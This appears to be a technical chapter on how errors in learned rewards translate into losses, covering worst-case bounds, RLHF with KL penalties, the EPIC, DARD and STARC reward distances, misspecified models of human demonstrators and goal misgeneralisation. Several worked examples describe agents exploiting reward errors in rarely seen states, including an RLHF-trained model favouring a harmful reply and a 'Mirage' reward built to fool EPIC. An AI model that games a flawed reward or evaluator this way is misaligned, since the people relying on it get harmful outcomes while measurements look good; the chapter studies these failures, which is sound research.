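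They also prove that two questions can be enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the actions and transitions differ. Learning the reward itself takes more questions as the number of states and the required precision increase. However, for each of the two questions, the tester sees the robot's complete policy in an environment built for the purpose. The tester must also know the true reward and be able to build any environment, and the robot must act optimally for some reward of its own.

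## Can an accurate-looking reward still lead to a large loss?

When a robot stops asking questions, it usually plans with a single learned reward as if it were the true one. If the learned reward is nearly right in every state, the resulting policy can't lose much. But nobody can check every state of a large problem, and a small average error is much weaker evidence that the loss will be small.

Suppose the learned reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most ε in every state. Replacing one with the other then changes the value of any fixed policy by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best policy under R̂. The loss of π̂ is the sum of three differences:

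V^{π*}_R − V^{π̂}_R = (V^{π*}_R − V^{π*}_R̂) + (V^{π*}_R̂ − V^{π̂}_R̂) + (V^{π̂}_R̂ − V^{π̂}_R)

The first and last brackets compare the same policy under the two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. Therefore

EVD(π̂, R) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

Skalse and Abate prove a more general version, in which any norm of the difference between two rewards bounds the difference in every policy's value, and therefore the regret. Singh and Yee's bound has the same form, but their ε is an error in Q-values. A reward error of ε can cause a Q-value error as large as ε/(1 − γ), so their bound here would be 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is ten times larger when γ = 0.9.

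The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose the robot must settle forever in one of two cells with true rewards ε and −ε, and R̂ is 0 in both. If it picks the wrong cell, it loses 2ε at every step from time 1, or 18ε in total with γ = 0.9, compared with a bound of 20ε. The bound is much looser in the two-route example. If the robot plans with A when B is true, the reward error is 0.3 for each terrain and the bound is 6, but the robot loses only 0.117 because it soon reaches the goal, where both rewards are 0.

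A learner needs evidence about every state to limit the error in every state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task themselves. If they follow the softmax rule, the paper gives an upper bound on the largest reward error, which depends on how often they visited each state. If we know only that their average regret shrinks over time, we can infer the preferred action in each state from their behaviour, but nothing general about the other actions.

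### A small average error

Suppose a third exit from the start cell leads to a loading bay, where the robot can stay forever. The bay's true reward is −1, because a robot parked there blocks deliveries, but R̂ gives it +1. The bay appears in one of 1,000 training records, and R̂ is correct for the other 999, so the average error is 2/1,000 = 0.002.

If the error were at most 0.002 in every state, the robot could lose no more than 0.04. Instead, it drives into the bay and stays there, which has an estimated value of 9 but a true value of −9. If C is the true reward for the other cells, the long route would have been worth −0.0855, so the robot loses about 8.91.

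The bay makes up 0.1% of the data, but the robot spends 90% of its discounted time there because planning steers it toward states where R̂ is high, including those where it is high by mistake. If R̂ had given the bay −3 instead of +1, the average error would be the same, but the robot would stay away and lose nothing.

We can still get a guarantee by comparing where a policy goes with where the data came from. Suppose no state's share of the policy's discounted time is more than K times its share of the data. If the average error on the data is δ, the policy's own average error is then at most Kδ. Repeating the argument above gives

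EVD(π̂, R) ≤ (K* + K̂) δ/(1 − γ)

where K* and K̂ are the ratios for π* and π̂. For the robot in the bay, K̂ is 0.9/0.001 = 900. This allows its value to be overestimated by 900 × 0.002/0.1 = 18, which is exactly the gap between 9 and −9.

Nobody knows K̂ before planning, but it can't exceed 1 divided by the rarest state's share of the data. If that share is 0.001, the loss is at most 20,000δ. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the average error δ would have to be below 0.000005.

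*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret if the data distribution is fixed and covers every state and action. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can produce a policy with high regret. This happens when a bad policy visits only states and actions that are rare in the data, because a learned reward can be far too high along that policy's whole path and still have a low average error.

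### Penalising departures from the data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its replies. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual form:

r = r_θ − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_θ is the learned reward, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r_θ/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

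Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand times. That reply has a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1, while every other reply has a true and learned reward of 0. The average error on the reference model's replies is again 0.002. The trained model gives the harmful reply 0.3% of the time with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 0.2, and 96% with λ = 0.1, where the loss is 0.96.

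The penalty is weak against rare replies because it grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. Always giving a reply with reference probability q incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/q), which is 6.9λ for a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8λ for one in a million. That thousandfold drop in probability divides a harmful reply's contribution to the average error by a thousand but only doubles the penalty for choosing it. A large λ protects the model but also blocks improvement. With λ = 1, a rare reply whose true reward was +1 would also stay at a probability of 0.3%.

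Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch between error and regret can persist under this kind of regularisation. The penalty used in practice may also differ from the one in the formula. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites an analysis showing that several common ways of estimating the KL term produce biased gradients. It also cites experiments in which the gap between a learned reward and a stronger reference reward grew as training continued.

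Another remedy is to collect new data from the states the optimised policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from an imperfect reward and corrects it using people's preferences between trajectories from a reference policy and trajectories from the best policy for the current reward. In the loading-bay example, the first trajectory from that best policy would show the robot parked in the bay. The paper bounds the accumulated regret to within a constant factor of what the most informative comparisons would achieve. The bound requires that both policies could still be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as comparing the best possible pair. Regret from the early rounds still counts, so the method suits a simulator better than a real loading bay.

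### Is the reward wrong, or the training?

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure that policy's loss under the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *rollout method* and criticises it for two reasons.

First, it mixes two kinds of error. If training produces a policy π instead of the exact optimum π̂, the measured loss is

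EVD(π, R) = EVD(π̂, R) + (V^{π̂}_R − V^π_R)

The first term is due to the reward and the second to the training. The second can be negative. If the robot plans with A when C is true, exact planning gives the short route and a loss of 0.7695. A failed training run that leaves the robot choosing between the routes with equal probability gives a loss of only 0.38475, so the bad reward looks better than it is.

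Second, the method tests a reward in only one environment. Suppose a user prefers place A to place B and place B to place C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and has no loss. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three for the user.

Neither criticism matters much to someone deciding whether to use a particular policy in a particular building, because that person needs to know the total loss, whatever caused it. The criticisms apply when EVD is used to score the reward itself.

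### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues instead measure the distance between two rewards directly, without training a policy. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first removes any potential-based shaping. Write m(s) for the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and m̄ for the average of m over random states. EPIC replaces the reward of each transition with

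R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ(m(s′) − m̄)

A potential at s or s′ enters the original reward and these averages with opposite signs, so it cancels. Subtracting m̄ cancels any constant.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

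In a 3 × 3 grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, so the rollout method could not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that optimising R_B when R_A is the true reward loses at most

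16K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

K has much the same role as before. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, including untested ones, but it can be very loose. With uniform coverage of nine cells and four actions, K can be as large as 9 × 9 × 4 = 324. With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 518‖R_A‖₂, although no policy can lose more than 20‖R_A‖₂.

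EPIC was more useful in experiments. In PointMaze, a simulated agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward, using transitions from random actions, an expert and a mixture of both. They then trained policies on each reward and measured the true return in the original maze and in a new one with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
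|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

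For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes. In the new maze, the policy trained on preferences did better than the one trained on the true reward. This would be impossible with perfect optimisation, so it shows how much the rollout method depends on how well the policies are trained.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat EPIC. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Experts never go there and random exploration rarely does, so with either kind of data, Mirage has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than any learned reward does. A policy trained on Mirage fails completely. Data from a mixture of the expert and random policies exposed the problem, because the mixture often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. EPIC doesn't require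 training a policy, but it can't detect an error that its data don't cover.

### Distances that use the transition function

EPIC pairs states at random, so it may evaluate a reward on transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network's training data contains no such transitions, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that uses a model of the environment to draw nearby, mostly realistic transitions instead. For learned rewards in two simulated environments, DARD predicted policy performance significantly better than earlier methods did. However, it assumes that the environment will behave much the same way after deployment.

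Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that neither distance measures exactly what matters. They want the distance to be zero when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment, and only then. One way to achieve this is to pick any fixed policy π and replace the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

This is the advantage Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which Kakade and Langford use to compare policies. Dividing it by its norm removes the scale, and the distance between the normalized advantages of two rewards is a STARC distance.

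The STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ limits how much someone can lose under R₁ by switching to a policy that is at least as good under R₂. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. Unlike EPIC, STARC also gives a lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch causes a large loss. EPIC's upper bound depends on ‖R₁‖₂, which can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same value.

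Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. A STARC distance with a different norm reached 0.873. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, but their sizes were largely uninformative.

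| Distance | Uses the transition function | Upper bound on loss | Lower bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Yes, for any environment with enough coverage | No |
| DARD | Yes | None proved | No |
| STARC | Yes, through samples | Yes, for that environment | Yes, for that environment |

STARC leaves out the absolute size of a loss, as the two-route example shows. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of STARC that runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. The robot has only one real decision, so the distance between B and C is 0 and the distance between A and B is 1. Yet the short route loses 0.117 under B and 0.7695 under C. STARC, like normalised EVD, treats these losses as equal because each is the largest possible under its own reward.

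Computing any of these distances also requires a second reward to compare with the learned one. When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger clusters of similar rewards, but methods trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

### Knowing the losses without knowing the reward

Under stronger assumptions, a learner can calculate EVD without identifying the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities can be used in place of the reward if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and the Q-values account for the demonstrator's own random choices in the future.

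To see why, write V(s) for log Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b. The softmax rule gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so it gives every policy the same EVD as the true reward.

Under A, a demonstrator takes the short route with probability 0.66 and the long one with probability 0.34. The loss of the long route under A is the difference between the logarithms of the unrounded probabilities, which is 0.666. The same calculation gives the short route a loss of 0.117 under B and 0.7695 under C.

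This result needs four things:

- **The right kind of randomness.** The demonstrator must choose better actions more often in exactly the way the softmax rule describes.
- **A known β.** The logarithms give β times the loss. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every loss comes out twice as large, although the ranking of policies stays correct.
- **A positive probability for every action.** An action missing from 100 demonstrations might have a probability of 1% or one in a billion, with logarithms of −4.6 and −20.7. The learner therefore knows least about the loss from the actions that the demonstrator avoids most.
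- **A fixed transition function and discount factor.** Both appear in the shaping term.

The data can't reveal a failure of the first assumption. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy for some reward, so the model fits a demonstrator who chooses by habit just as well as one who weighs the consequences. The inferred losses are then precise but may be unrelated to what the demonstrator wants.

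The last assumption no longer holds once the environment changes. In the two-route problem, the stand-in reward is zero outside the start cell, because every other cell offers only one action, taken with probability 1, and log 1 = 0. Suppose B is true, and ice now makes the robot stay in each paved cell half the time. The long route's true value falls from −0.513 to about −0.893, so taking it loses 0.263. The stand-in reward has no penalty for paving, so the robot still calculates a loss of 0 for the long route.

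The term γE[V(s′)] is an average over the old transitions, so when the transitions change, it no longer matches the shaping term that would cancel. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes the discount factor as known for a similar reason, since recovering it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

To predict losses in a new environment, the learner needs extra information about the reward, such as an action in each state whose reward it already knows. Economists often assume that doing nothing earns 0. *Just Classification* also allows the learner to get the average reward in each state from a second data source that records outcomes but not actions. In a simulation with 20 actions, 5,000 extra trajectories cut the mean squared error of the recovered reward from 0.443 to 0.210. A wrong assumption about the known action's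 reward would distort the recovered reward without changing how well it fits the behaviour.

### When the true reward is not a candidate

All the measures of uncertainty in Bayesian IRL cover only the candidate rewards. If none of those rewards is right, every measure can indicate a small loss when the actual loss is large.

Suppose the demonstrations have ruled out A, leaving only B and C. The long route has an EVD of 0 under both, so its average loss, VaR, CVaR and worst-case loss are all 0. After the demonstrations, somebody paints the second paved cell, and driving through the wet paint has a true reward of −5 on top of the usual penalty. The robot's features record only paving and gravel. If B gives the correct terrain rewards, the long route is now worth −0.513 − 0.81 × 5 = −4.563, while the short route is still worth −0.63. The robot therefore loses 3.933 by taking the long route,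 and more demonstrations from before the painting would not reduce that loss.

New demonstrations would help here, but the robot might learn the wrong reason for avoiding the paving. If a demonstrator takes the short route to avoid the wet paint, the robot could infer that paving itself is bad. It would then choose correctly in this corridor but might choose wrongly in the next, where the paving is dry.

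By the guarantee at the start of this section, if some candidate is within ε of the true reward in every state, any policy's EVD under that candidate is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of its true EVD. A small reported loss is therefore still informative when the candidates are only slightly wrong. In the paint example, ε is 5 and the bound is 100, which is too large to be useful.

Better algorithms can't entirely solve this. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on any learner's worst-case expected regret when the true reward lies a set distance outside the class of functions the learner can represent. The construction places errors on options that are rare in the data. The hardest problem may change as the sample grows, so the result does not show that any one problem stays hard indefinitely.

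### People who don't fit the model

A wrong model of the demonstrator can do similar harm even if the true reward is among the candidates. The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a person would need perfect estimates of the Q-values to follow it exactly. Real people also misjudge consequences, and they may have goals that the model can't express.

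**Confusing means with ends.** Someone judging a step may credit it for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a three-state example in which the learned reward equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The agent waits in a neutral state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with some probability, say 10%, and leads to an unpleasant state with reward −1. From there the agent can move to a goal with a reward of, say, 10, after which it returns to the neutral state. The best policy keeps repeating this cycle and earns an average of 0.75 per step.

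The unpleasant state is valuable because the goal comes next. With these numbers, its learned reward is 7.5 above the neutral state's, and the goal's is 9.25 above it. Measured relative to the neutral state, going round would earn the agent an average learned reward of about 1.4 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 7.5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step. By the paper's theorem, this happens whenever the goal's reward is above about 1.12.

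Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 chooses between a prize of 1 now and a prize of 2 after ten steps. The later prize is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 to them, so they usually take the earlier one. A robot that knows the size of the earlier prize but assumes γ = 0.99 infers from their choice frequencies that the later prize is only about 0.77. If both prizes are then offered immediately, the robot takes the prize of 1 and calculates a loss of 0, although the true loss is 2 − 1 = 1.

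**Attitudes to risk.** Most IRL methods assume that people maximise expected return. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) argues that this assumption is wrong for many decisions, including those in driving and finance. In its example, people choose between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many would gamble if they had already earned €1,000 but take the €50 if they had earned nothing. A policy that depends only on the current state can't represent this effect of past earnings.

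Suppose the gamble pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, and a cautious person always takes the guaranteed €50 instead. A robot that assumes they maximise expected return concludes that €150 is worth less to them than two payments of €50. If it then chooses for them between a guaranteed €150 and two guaranteed payments of €50, it takes the €100, even though the person would have taken the €150.

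Lazzati and Metelli model caution separately from the reward, with a utility function applied to the total return. Even when the reward is known, behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions, and some of them give wrong predictions after the transitions change. Demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity. EVD is the wrong loss for a cautious person because it compares average returns, and a cautious person would accept a lower average for more safety.

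### Goals that come apart in rare situations

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, like the mouse that runs to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese. The reward may be correct throughout training, but the average return doesn't show the problem, just as the average error didn't show the error at the loading bay.

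Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than C under the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always pursues the corner loses at most 1 in the distinguishing mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse. With α = ε = 0.01 and C = 0.5, if all the mazes after deployment are distinguishing, a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average in training can lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

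Minimax regret removes this gap by evaluating the policy on the maze where its regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated it with training methods in which an adversary keeps selecting mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, ordinary training on random mazes failed unless about 10% of them were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.

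In a harder task with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. It estimated regret as the agent's highest past return in that maze minus its current return. Agents rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the estimates there were too low and the adversary overlooked those mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact optimal return instead, the same adversary worked in all three of their tasks, even with only one distinguishing maze in 100,000.

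These methods assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those cases. If the reward were learned, the adversary would calculate regret using the same faulty reward that the agent is trained on. In the loading-bay example, it would find high regret wherever the robot failed to drive into the bay, and training would teach the robot to drive in.
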